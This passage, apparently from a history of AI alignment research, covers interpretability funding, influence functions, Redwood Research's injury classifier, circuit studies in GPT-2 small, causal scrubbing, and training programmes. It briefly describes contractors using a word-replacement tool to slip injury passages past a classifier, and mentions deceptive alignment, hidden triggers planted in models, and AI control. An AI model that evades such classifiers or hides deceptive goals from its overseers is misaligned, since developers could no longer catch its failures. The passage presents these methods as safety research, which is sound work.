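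This research only partly fits Olah's requirements. It produced a testable account of a mechanism in standard networks. But the researchers decided beforehand to look for facts with a subject, a relation and an object, so they would not have found an algorithm nobody expected.

Both papers acknowledge an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. But the first version of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* appeared in February 2022, two months before the awards, so Bau's group was already doing this kind of research. The grant helped an existing interpretability group do more and connected it to the alignment field, but no one there gave up another subject because of it.

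For Bau, at least, the 2021 "experiment" led to several years of support. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended another $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting language models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), on how models represent a task learned from examples in a prompt, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for Bau and three of his coauthors. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists $116,072 in September 2023 for a postdoctoral position in Bau's lab, though Good Ventures now gives the amount as $72,062. It also lists a further two-year grant of $1,095,017 in 2024.

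### Tracing behaviour to training data

Roger Grosse's group at the University of Toronto worked on a quite different kind of explanation, influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Finding the exact answer means retraining the model without that example, which takes far too much computation to repeat for every example, so researchers use an approximation. Earlier studies had found that for neural networks the approximation often disagreed with actual retraining, and had described it as fragile.

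*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains the disagreement. In one test on handwritten digits, Grosse and his coauthors compared the estimated effects of removing examples with the effects of retraining a small network from scratch. The correlation was −0.55, worse than useless. But the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer to another question: starting from the trained network, which weights would fit the removed example worse while changing as little else as possible? Those weights minimise

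(average change in predictions on the training data) − *ε* × (error on the removed example) + (*λ*/2) × (squared distance from the current weights),

where *ε* sets how strongly to forget the example and *λ* how closely to stay to the current weights. The estimates were accurate answers to this question, and researchers had been checking them against a different one. For purposes such as finding mislabelled training examples, the new question serves just as well.

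*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the approach to much larger models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still presents the 2022 formulation as a classical one.

It is doubtful how much credit Open Philanthropy can take for this. The 2022 paper acknowledges support from the governments of Ontario and Canada and from companies, but doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. Influence functions also connect a model's behaviour to its training data but don't identify the algorithm the weights carry out, and identifying that algorithm was the first thing Olah had asked for. Either Grosse proposed a different project, or Open Philanthropy was already applying the requirements loosely when it chose the winners.

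## Redwood Research's move into interpretability and out again

Open Philanthropy gave $20 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that began in mid-2021, in two grants of about $10 million each, one in 2021 and one in 2022. This was more than it gave to all the projects it chose through its 2021 call for proposals combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Redwood another $1.27 million. The FTX Future Fund promised $6.6 million but never paid it. About a third of what Redwood received went to Constellation, an office it ran for several alignment organisations, leaving around $14 million for its own work.

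Redwood's budget was large for its small staff. It had between 6 and 15 researchers over its first two years, or 20 at the peak counting interns. After several rounds of layoffs and departures, it had about 10 in early 2023. Few of its researchers had much experience in machine learning research. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had come from MIRI. Christiano, who had proposed one of the first projects, sat on the board, as did one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives.

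Redwood's staff were already working on another alignment problem, and some of them dropped it for interpretability, whereas newcomers who chose interpretability in 2022 had no earlier alignment work to give up.

### The injury classifier

In its first project, Redwood tried to make a language model that would never fail in one chosen way. The model continued snippets of fan fiction for a couple of sentences, and any continuation that could plausibly describe an injury counted as a failure. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such continuations so that the system could reject them.

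Fan fiction was a stand-in for a future the team imagined, in which companies would use language models to choose actions, some of which might be catastrophic even if taken only once. Random testing is a poor way to find rare, serious failures. If a system fails once in every 100,000 cases, a test on 10,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet the system will fail around a hundred times over ten million uses.

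The team therefore used adversarial training. It paid contractors to find passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, trained the classifier on those passages, and then repeated the process. A software tool showed the contractors which words affected the classifier's output. They could click on a word to get suggested replacements that would make the classifier less likely to flag the passage.

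Shlegeris and Greenblatt say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026) that the classifier became somewhat harder to fool than one trained by standard methods. But it fell well short of the goal, because it still let injuries through when the team sampled passages at random, without trying to trick it.

Redwood's first write-up made the results sound better than they were. Several people objected, most helpfully Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Redwood apologised in a second post and drew more cautious conclusions. Shlegeris blames the overstatement partly on competition with Anthropic, which was recruiting the same people. Redwood wanted to be the obvious place for alignment researchers to work, and he felt pressure to "project strength". NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper in 2022, but the paper has had little influence. When Anthropic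 later built classifiers to stop people from misusing its models, Shlegeris asked one of the researchers whether Redwood's paper had helped, and the researcher said it mostly hadn't.

### Why Redwood took up interpretability

In late 2021 the team still thought the classifier project had gone well, a judgement that Shlegeris now considers a little premature. It split its research between two groups, one continuing adversarial training and the other starting to study interpretability.

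Shlegeris gives several reasons for the choice. Anthropic had shared the unpublished research that became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the direction looked promising. Christiano, who talked often with Redwood's leaders, thought the idea was reasonable and suggested some first projects. Shlegeris also thought interpretability would suit him, because he believed he was better than many alignment researchers at inventing mathematical concepts and designing experiments around them. He regrets this last reason the most, because he has since decided that inventing concepts was far from the most useful skill in this kind of research.

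Shlegeris describes Redwood choosing interpretability roughly the way scientists usually pick a topic, because a neighbouring group had exciting results, a respected adviser approved, and the work seemed a good fit. He doesn't recall anyone at Redwood making the worst-case argument that behaviour can't expose a deceptive model and that researchers must therefore look inside.

Shlegeris was still interested in worst-case thinking and published his essay on it in the same months. He also writes that if interpretability had fully succeeded, developers would have used it to check whether an AI system was plotting against them, and wouldn't have deployed it if it was. Such a check would address the worry about deceptive alignment, which probably explains why interpretability seemed worth a large effort. But that worry was already years old, so it doesn't explain why Redwood started in late 2021.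 Shlegeris also regrets the decision and is looking back over several years, so he may remember the weaker reasons best.

Ryan Greenblatt came to interpretability from worst-case theory. When he joined Redwood in December 2021, he worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, a proposed way to check a model's internals for signs that it would behave badly on inputs too rare for testers to find. He didn't work with an actual model for some time. Shlegeris remembers this as a "glorious, optimistic time" when Redwood thought Christiano's group might produce the main theoretical ideas within a couple of months. The group didn't, and Greenblatt's own theory stalled, so Redwood moved him to interpretability.

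### Who gets the drink?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), Redwood's best-known interpretability result, explains how the language model GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, and the model rated the right name more likely than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Shlegeris, a co-author, recalls that his main contribution was to suggest looking for "the biggest circuit ever".

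A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found groups of attention heads that do roughly this.

1. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
2. At the end of the sentence, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up that record and steer the next group away from "John".
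3. The name mover heads, which would otherwise look at every name, now look mostly at "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence and again on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. Then they replaced one head's output, along one route through the network, with its output from the second run. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that route had been carrying information the model needed. After finding the name movers this way, they looked for the heads that influenced them, and so on.

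The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and some of the heads surprised the researchers. Induction heads, which others had studied for their role in continuing repeated patterns, helped signal that a name had occurred before. Two other heads made the correct answer less likely, perhaps because less confident predictions reduce the model's loss when it is wrong.

The backup name movers were the strangest components. They normally do little for the task, but they start copying the right name when someone switches off the ordinary name movers. This makes it harder to test a component by removing it, because if the output barely changes, the component may have been doing nothing or another one may have taken over.

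Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit could do the task as well as the whole model, whether it left out anything the model used, and whether it included anything unnecessary. The circuit did better than a simpler one but failed the most difficult tests. They also didn't explain the MLP layers, although the model couldn't do the task when they switched off every MLP layer after the first.

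"Interpretability in the Wild" described itself as the largest known attempt to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. It covered only one behaviour, on 15 sentence patterns, in a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. Shlegeris now thinks the paper helped the field partly by showing that circuits wouldn't be as neat as people had hoped.

### Causal scrubbing

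Wang and colleagues had to devise their own tests, as most people in the field did. Some groups deleted components, some edited them, and others collected several kinds of indirect evidence. Redwood wanted a single test that could score almost any explanation, and *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed one.

An explanation of a network implies that many changes to the network's activations should make no difference. For example, if a component only records whether a name is a repeat, its activation on one sentence with a repeated name should be interchangeable with its activation on another. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these changes at once as the explanation allows.

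1. *State the hypothesis.* The researcher draws the suspected algorithm as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a component of the network. The hypothesis claims that anything left unmatched doesn't matter.
2. *Swap the activations.* For a matched component, the researcher picks a random input on which that step of the algorithm would have the same result, and uses the component's activation from that input. For an unmatched component, any random input will do. The same procedure applies to whatever feeds into each matched component, all the way back to the input.
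3. *Measure the performance that survives.* The researcher repeats the swaps on many inputs and compares the network's average loss, a penalty for bad predictions, with its normal loss.

Suppose, for example, that a network reads three dice and answers "yes" if the first or the second shows more than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first die, component B checks the second, and nothing else matters. To test this on the roll 5, 2, 6, the researcher replaces A's activation with the one from the roll 4, 1, 1, whose first die is also above 3, and B's with the one from 6, 3, 2, whose second die is also 3 or below. The other components get activations from random rolls. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers "yes". If A also depends on the third die, some swaps will cause wrong answers.

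The score compares three losses:

performance recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₘ) × 100%

Here *L*ₘ is the loss of the normal model, *L*ₛ is the loss after the swaps, and *L*₀ is a baseline, such as the loss when the model's answers are shuffled among the inputs. If the dice network has a normal loss of 0.1, a baseline loss of 1.1 and a loss of 0.3 after the swaps, the score is 0.8 / 1.0, or 80%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true percentage.

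Researchers had more often tested components by setting their activations to zero or to an average. As Christiano had warned about the curve detectors, this can do unusual damage because it may put the network into a state it never normally enters. An activation taken from another input has the usual size and variation but is unrelated to the input being tested.

Worst-case ideas had more influence on this method than on Redwood's decision to enter the field. An earlier draft of *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, acknowledged a strong influence from ARC's then-unpublished heuristic arguments. Like ARC, Redwood's researchers were interested in explanations that no person would need to understand. For instance, a computer might search for explanations of why a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong model choose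 similar actions, and the structure of those explanations might reveal whether the strong model was only pretending to be aligned.

### The scores

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that it had already studied in detail. The transformer classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced, such as "(())", or unbalanced, such as "())(", and is almost always correct.

A sequence of brackets is balanced if it passes two tests. It must have as many opening brackets as closing ones, and when it is read from right to left, the opening brackets read so far must never outnumber the closing ones. Redwood hypothesized that two attention heads carry out the first test and also check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket, while a third head carries out the second test.

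This explanation recovered 93% of the performance. When the researchers added claims about where the two counting heads get their information, the score fell to 88%. Adding claims about the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both sets gave 72%. The more specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more opportunities to fail.

Redwood's scale makes a score of 72% look better than it is. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance, without looking at the brackets, would give a loss of 0.573, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed network. That constant guess would score about 87% on Redwood's scale. The scale's baseline, which shuffles the network's answers, is easy to beat because the network is extremely confident. Shuffling therefore produces many confident mistakes, which the loss penalizes heavily.

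Redwood's researchers conceded that they should have reported this comparison. They still thought the explanation was meaningful, because the swaps leave the network overconfident without destroying all its information. The scrubbed network's accuracy supports them, since it got 82% of answers right, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

The second test examined induction heads, which Anthropic had presented as a simple two-step circuit. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) studied them in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer, using text in which repeated patterns were likely to help prediction. The model's baseline loss, measured with its induction heads working from unrelated text, was 0.213. Their normal input lowered the loss to 0.160, and the researchers measured how much of that 0.053 improvement each hypothesis preserved.

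Redwood first tested three parts of the standard account separately. The claim that an induction head searches using only the current token recovered 51%. The claim that it finds the match using what a first-layer head copied from each token to the next recovered 79%. The claim that it then copies only the token it has found recovered 90%. Tested together, the three claims recovered only 35%.

The researchers then revised the hypothesis and tested it again.

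| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| They also use how all first-layer heads typically attend to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| They also compare the last three tokens, instead of one | 76% |
| As above, but with four first-layer heads left fully intact | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but treating three first-layer heads as if they looked only at the current token | 86% |

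An example from ordinary text shows why the third line makes sense. The model splits "Dursley", a name in the first *Harry Potter* book, into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "ley" is more likely to come after "D" and "urs" than after "urs" alone. Leaving heads intact amounts to making no claim about what they do, so the 91% version explains less than it seems to. Redwood therefore preferred the 86% version.

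These results show that induction heads, which the field had treated as a well-understood circuit, rely on several things the usual description leaves out. That may not have shocked the people who first described the circuit. When Redwood told some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's induction heads paper about the experiment and asked them to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right.

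A high score wouldn't have proved an explanation correct either. The hypothesis that the whole network matters allows no damaging swaps and scores 100%, but explains nothing. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't tell which one a component detects. A comment under *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that the method compares average losses. If the swaps change the losses on two inputs from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1, the average stays at 2 and the hypothesis passes, although the network now behaves differently on both. Redwood suggested letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the result most, so that vague explanations would fail.

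### "Is" or "was"

While Shlegeris worked on causal scrubbing, Greenblatt tried to find out how small language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". Shlegeris and Greenblatt say most of this research was never published, so other researchers haven't been able to check it.

Greenblatt chose a behaviour to study because it mattered a lot to the model's overall performance, without knowing whether it would be easy to explain. Most people who looked for circuits picked behaviour that seemed easy to explain, such as completing a repeated name, an approach he compares to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

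Greenblatt rewrote the model's calculation as a sum of simpler parts. First-order terms give the effect of each word on the prediction, second-order terms give the effect of pairs of words, and so on. In an invented example, "yesterday" might add 2 points to "was" and "currently" 2 points to "is", while a second-order term subtracts 1 point when "not" comes before "yesterday". If a few such terms had accounted for most of the prediction, he could have written them down as a set of rules.

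Greenblatt read an enormous amount of web text and found that the model followed a huge number of small rules. For example, it would pay slightly more attention to a word if it was capitalised, and then another term would partly cancel the effect. He could list many of these rules but saw no clear way to summarise them. The only way he saw to reproduce the model's statistics was to train another model.

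He concluded that it is easy to mistake one mechanism behind a behaviour for the whole explanation. If a researcher changes one component and the prediction changes as expected, that component is part of the explanation, but it might account for only 10% of the behaviour, with hundreds of smaller mechanisms making up the rest. Greenblatt thinks researchers too rarely report what fraction of the effect they have explained.

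Shlegeris has suggested that the mess may arise because networks have no equivalent of a protein. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its parts are physically attached and so affect one another far more than they affect anything else. In a network, every description simpler than the basic arithmetic might leave out a lot. This is a conjecture, and the evidence came from very small models, some of which Greenblatt had designed to make the calculations easier. He thinks larger models are mostly no easier to understand, though they may be in some respects.

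### Giving it up

Shlegeris dates the change of mind about interpretability to around December 2022, when Redwood was running REMIX, a training programme in mechanistic interpretability. During the participants' week off, he asked himself whether the research was worth so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt says they had both become much more pessimistic about the research before the programme began.

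The scores bothered them a great deal. They had believed the field had good explanations of a few behaviours, but some of those explanations did badly on the first systematic test they ran. Greenblatt says they felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature", which seemed to them to overstate how much the field understood, though he acknowledges they may have read it carelessly.

But they also weren't sure how to read their own scores. In a comment some months after *Causal Scrubbing* came out, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew what the numbers meant. At 95%, he would have been inclined to accept an explanation as basically correct. At the scores they were getting, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough for alignment or "so wrong as to be basically useless", a difference that matters a lot to someone worried about deception in the unexplained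 parts of a network.

The other problem was finding a use for the explanations. Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered when a safety researcher would need to know what was happening inside a model. In nearly every case, they thought of an easier method that didn't require a person to understand the network.

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where methods that use a model's internals would beat methods that don't, and deliberately compared everything with simple alternatives. In one project, it tried to detect hidden triggers planted in a model. The researchers began with sophisticated techniques related to causal scrubbing but found that simple ones worked better. Redwood later turned to AI control, the study of how a company could use AI systems safely even if they might be misaligned.

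Redwood's reasons for leaving interpretability were closer to worst-case thinking than its reasons for entering. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had seriously aimed to explain what a network does, and they gave up when the explanations turned out to have large gaps. A researcher who, like Olah, hoped only to notice some problems some of the time could have continued despite the same scores. Greenblatt complains that the field has slipped toward this more modest aim without much acknowledgement. He cites Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views, which describes the hope of turning whole models into readable code, and asks what became of that hope.

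### Was it a mistake?

Shlegeris said in the podcast that Redwood should simply not have done interpretability, and should have thought harder about how AI development would go and what a realistic safety plan would look like. Greenblatt called that view "pretty reasonable" but said he had no strong opinion about what Redwood should have done.

Some of their regrets are more about Redwood than about interpretability. Greenblatt says they made many of their mistakes because they weren't very good researchers at the time. They spent too long on computing infrastructure and looked for one method that would explain everything. Shlegeris wishes they had worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever was in front of them and reporting what they saw. A better-run project might also have left interpretability, but Redwood's experience is weaker evidence against the field than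 its founder's disappointment suggests.

Shlegeris also rates the work higher than the decision to do it. In a later review under the *Causal Scrubbing* post, he called it "a solid intellectual contribution" and said its score was by far the most reasonable measure of an explanation. He thought its main value was negative, in that it persuaded Redwood to stop. He didn't think it had persuaded many others. He wrote that the method was annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad, so few had much incentive to use it.

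Other comments on Redwood Research's post were more favorable. One commenter had applied the test to explanations of how toy networks do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and found the explanations held up quite well. The same commenter listed other researchers who had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. A researcher who helped develop ACDC, a method that searches for circuits automatically, said causal scrubbing had inspired it. Another commenter liked the idea but worried that its standard for a real circuit was too strict.

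The indirect object paper impressed even outside critics who considered Redwood's output disappointing for its budget. But they thought it no more impressive than the best interpretability work of the time by two independent researchers or by two PhD students, who had far less money.

Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has since overcorrected, as it now prefers projects that seem easy to finish and likely to help a little. He thinks the safety field as a whole makes too few ambitious bets, and he would like to see one on translating a model's private reasoning into something people can read.

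## The training programmes MLAB, MATS and REMIX

Redwood's leaders were losing confidence in interpretability just as they began teaching it to a large group of newcomers in REMIX. REMIX was the only one of the three programmes that was entirely about interpretability. The other two had already been training people for alignment research for about a year. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood also ran, taught practical machine learning. The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS) gave newcomers a mentor and a research project.

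| Programme | Dates | Length | Participants | Interpretability content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, first run | January 2022 | 3 weeks, plus an optional fourth | 28 | 3 of 17 listed topics |
| MLAB, second run | August–September 2022 | 3 weeks | About 40 places planned | Probably somewhat more |
| MATS, first cohort | Winter 2021–22 | 6-week part-time trial, then 2 months | Roughly 10–15 in the trial | Not a focus |
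| MATS, second cohort | Summer 2022 | 5 weeks online, 8 in Berkeley | 31 | At least one project |
| MATS, third cohort | Winter 2022–23 | 6 weeks online, 2 months in Berkeley | 58 | One topic among many |
| REMIX | Winter 2022–23 | At least a month | 30–50 places planned | All of it |

### Three weeks of building models

Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure organised the first ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which offered about 20 people three weeks of intensive teaching. The two organisations paid for travel, housing and food. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris (username Buck) invited applications in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021).

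The 28 participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. They rebuilt well-known networks from their basic parts, including an image classifier and GPT-2, and learned to train large models across many processors. They also tried interpretability techniques on the networks they had built. Buck and Nadeau (2022) reported in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that participants were surprised by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment. Shlegeris thought that alignment research on real models needed much the same skills as any other work with them. He included interpretability throughout partly because it was a good way to learn how the models worked.

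The organisers expected to teach transformer interpretability more systematically in the second run, because Redwood had spent much of the time since the first run researching it.

Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run. About two thirds of those who attended were students who couldn't take a job straight away. Redwood had no plans for a third run, but others reused the material. *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* describes a two-week course in England that was based on it and kept interpretability in the programme.

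### A programme for theorists

SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, started MATS in late 2021 to increase the number of people working on alignment theory, by which the organisers meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. During a paid trial of ten hours a week, each participant chose an existing piece of research from Hubinger's list, often a forum post, and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it. Hubinger then decided who would go on to two months of original research.

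So while Open Philanthropy was asking for interpretability proposals, it was also paying for MATS, a programme to train theorists. The second cohort had seven mentors, from organisations including OpenAI, ARC and MIRI, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. One member of the cohort, Bilal Chughtai, worked with Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda on a mechanistic interpretability project about how small networks learn a kind of abstract algebra.

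SERI listed 17 mentors when it advertised the third cohort. They included Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's early transformer papers, but also Nate Soares and the theorist Vanessa Kosoy. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists eight papers by members of this cohort. Two are mainly attempts to explain a network's internals. In one of these, researchers studied a maze-solving network and found eleven channels, or sets of activations, that track where the goal is. By changing these activations, they could partly control where the network went. In two more papers, researchers changed a language model's activations to steer what it writes. The other four don't examine internals. Participants also ran a study group on mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability had become a popular choice within MATS, but the programme still covered other research.

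Open Philanthropy's support for MATS grew quickly. It gave $195,000 for the first cohort, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists $1,008,127 for the second. For the third, it gave one grant of $2,047,268 and three more totalling $1,538,000. Its *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) lists another $457,380 so that one cohort could continue in London. These grants total about $5.2 million, across all the topics MATS covered. Redwood paid for REMIX, but most of Redwood's own money also came from Open Philanthropy.

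### The plan for REMIX

On 27 October 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) invited applications for a research programme in Berkeley that winter. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people, and outside critics later gave the same range. It would pay participants for their time and cover their housing and travel. Applicants had to be comfortable with Python and linear algebra but didn't need interpretability experience. Redwood was especially keen on people who had done experiments in other sciences, such as biology, physics or economics.

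REMIX was meant to have many small groups explain different behaviours of small language models at the same time, mostly in GPT-2 small. By default, Redwood's staff would direct their research. The organisers wanted to know whether the mechanisms they had found in the indirect object study also appeared in other tasks and models. A larger collection of explained behaviours would help answer this, and might also help them build tools to automate the work. They also hoped to hire some participants and practise running a big collaborative project, in case alignment research ever needed one.

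Until then, Redwood had thought it couldn't divide interpretability work among so many people because there was no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. If 40 beginners each produced an explanation, a few experienced researchers would have had to check them all by hand. Redwood now had causal scrubbing, and the organisers planned to require it for all serious results. They also had a software library that made complicated experiments on a model's internals much quicker to set up.

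Participants would spend the first week repeating Redwood's own research:

- On Monday they would learn to read and change activations with the library.
- On Tuesday they would reproduce known results about induction heads, and on Wednesday test explanations of them with causal scrubbing.
- On Thursday they would do the same for the network that classifies brackets.
- On Friday they would repeat part of the indirect object study.

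After that they would choose behaviours, guess how the model produced them, test the guesses and refine them. One Redwood researcher described the usual experience as "oh cool, I was kind of right but also kind of wrong", followed by another round. Designing a fair test was harder than coming up with a guess. An explanation that was roughly right but incomplete could fail, and a careless researcher might then discard it.

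Nadeau and colleagues explained why the work mattered for safety by pointing to the problem at the core of ELK, so Redwood was now using Christiano's argument for looking inside models to recruit beginners. This is better evidence of how the organisers justified the research than of why people applied, since applicants were also offered pay, training and the chance of an important discovery.

Shlegeris acknowledged that the planned research was far from detecting deception. He called it "streetlight interpretability", and he already suspected that Redwood's messy "is" or "was" results were more typical of language models than the indirect object circuit. He thought the research was probably worth doing, but he distrusted that judgement enough that training people and gaining experience were part of the reason for going ahead.

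It is hard to establish how well the month went. In early 2023, outside critics reported, based on conversations, that many of the projects had failed for lack of mentoring. They also asked why Redwood had brought in so many people to work on an agenda it expected to drop within about six months. But one participant said afterwards that life could "just be an order of magnitude better".

### Two papers that came out of it

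At least two papers can be traced to REMIX. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) thanked Redwood for the programme, which they said had provided many of the paper's ideas, techniques and collaborations. Redwood also gave them computing and travel support afterwards.

Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model nearly always gives high probability to endings above 17. They scored it by adding up the probability of the later years and subtracting the probability of the rest. They found that several attention heads pick out the start year and pass it to the last few MLP layers, which raise the probability of the later years.

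To test this account, they gave the real sentence only to the connections in their proposed circuit. The rest of the network received a sentence with a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no end years. The model still got 89.5% of its normal score. When they swapped the two sentences, the score became negative, meaning the model favoured years that were too early.

Hanna and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in one of the layers. No single neuron could compare two numbers, but the ten most important could do so roughly when added together. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned "greater than" in general or had memorised which years come after which.

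The circuit also explains a mistake that GPT-2 small makes. When the model is given the year a war ended, such as 1732, and has to predict the year it started, it uses the same circuit and predicts a later year instead of an earlier one. A developer who knew only that the model did well on the original sentences would have had no particular reason to expect this.

The other paper tried to automate the search for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that most studies of this kind followed the same routine. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the network, and then test one component after another. Their method, ACDC, does the last step. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal along each connection with the signal from an altered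 sentence. It permanently removes the connection if

*D*(without the connection) − *D*(with it) < *τ*,

where *D* measures how far the trimmed network's predictions differ from the full model's, and *τ* is a limit the researcher sets. Suppose *τ* is 0.01 and *D* is 0.020. If removing a connection raises *D* to 0.023, ACDC removes it. If *D* would rise to 0.060, the connection stays.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and people had already found all 68 by hand. It did less well elsewhere, tending to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the two odd heads in the indirect object circuit. Its results also depended heavily on the settings. Still, it directly addressed one of the organisers' hopes for REMIX, that more examples would help to automate the research. Conmy and colleagues wrote that the paper "would not have been possible" without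 Redwood's support through the programme, where Oliver Hayman had worked on an earlier prototype.

Several of these researchers stayed in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists Arthur Conmy at Google DeepMind, Stefan Heimersheim at Apollo Research and Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI. But REMIX didn't introduce all of them to the subject, and its clearest successes depended on people who were already doing this kind of research. Garriga-Alonso had already helped to write the causal scrubbing work. Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, who supervised the greater-than study, were both co-authors of the indirect object paper. Conmy had also written about his favourite parts of MLAB in *Technical AI Alignment*.

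### Why beginners could do it

A person can start mechanistic interpretability research with very little equipment. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take up around half a gigabyte, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. GPT-3's parameters need about 350 gigabytes even at two bytes each. A researcher could study a behaviour of GPT-2 small with a few hundred input sentences generated by a short program, whereas studying training on human feedback required a model good enough to be worth training and people to judge its answers.

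Experiments on neural networks are also unusually easy to control compared with experiments on animals. The REMIX organisers pointed out that a researcher can run the same computation twice, changing only one word, and read any activation at any point. Results arrive in seconds or minutes, so a beginner can make many mistakes in an afternoon and learn from each. Theoretical alignment research lacks this quick feedback, and a newcomer may spend months on an idea before anyone finds the flaw.

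Many of the easy discoveries that Olah had advertised also remained to be made, and the indirect object study provided a method to copy. A project could fit into a month, and if it worked, it produced a diagram to show an employer or funder.

Neel Nanda made all this available to people outside the programmes. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and changing the activations of models like GPT-2, with notebooks that run in a browser. In December he published *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide that covers the basic mathematics, then building a transformer, then a first small project. Later that month he began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series that grades problems by difficulty and marks some as suitable for beginners. Few other parts of alignment had comparable materials.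 For example, a student interested in deceptive alignment in 2022 could read about the problem but would have struggled to find a list of weekend projects.

These advantages have little to do with whether interpretability is the best way to make AI safe. They also pulled people toward streetlight interpretability, since a beginner with a month to spare will choose something that looks easy to explain over a project like Greenblatt's on "is" or "was".

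### Where participants went

The best figures on careers come from MATS. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which was in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%). Interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue with research, though the survey gives no percentage.

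Only 46% of alumni replied to the survey, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni in total, and 56 of the respondents reported doing alignment research. The share of all alumni doing alignment research was therefore presumably somewhere between 36%, if no non-respondents were doing it, and 90%, if all of them were. The survey data can't narrow that range much further.

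It is harder to tell what these people would have done otherwise. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort, 24% said they might otherwise have done alignment research alone, and 13% said they might have done it with a mentor. They could choose more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% might have been doing similar work that winter anyway. The question covered only those months, and some of the others would probably have entered the field later.

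BlueDot's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that 123 graduates of its larger, introductory course now work roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Of the 105 additional people, BlueDot credits the course with only 20. It believes that it helped the other 85 find good opportunities, but that they would have gone into AI safety regardless. If MATS and REMIX were similar, about four in five of their apparent recruits would have entered the field anyway. The two programmes may have had a greater effect because they offered months of mentoring or daily research, but their applicants were also more committed to begin with.

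Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues that without such programmes junior researchers would have to move to a research hub and hope that a potential mentor answered their emails. That seems plausible for people with no contacts, although Kidd has a stake in the conclusion.

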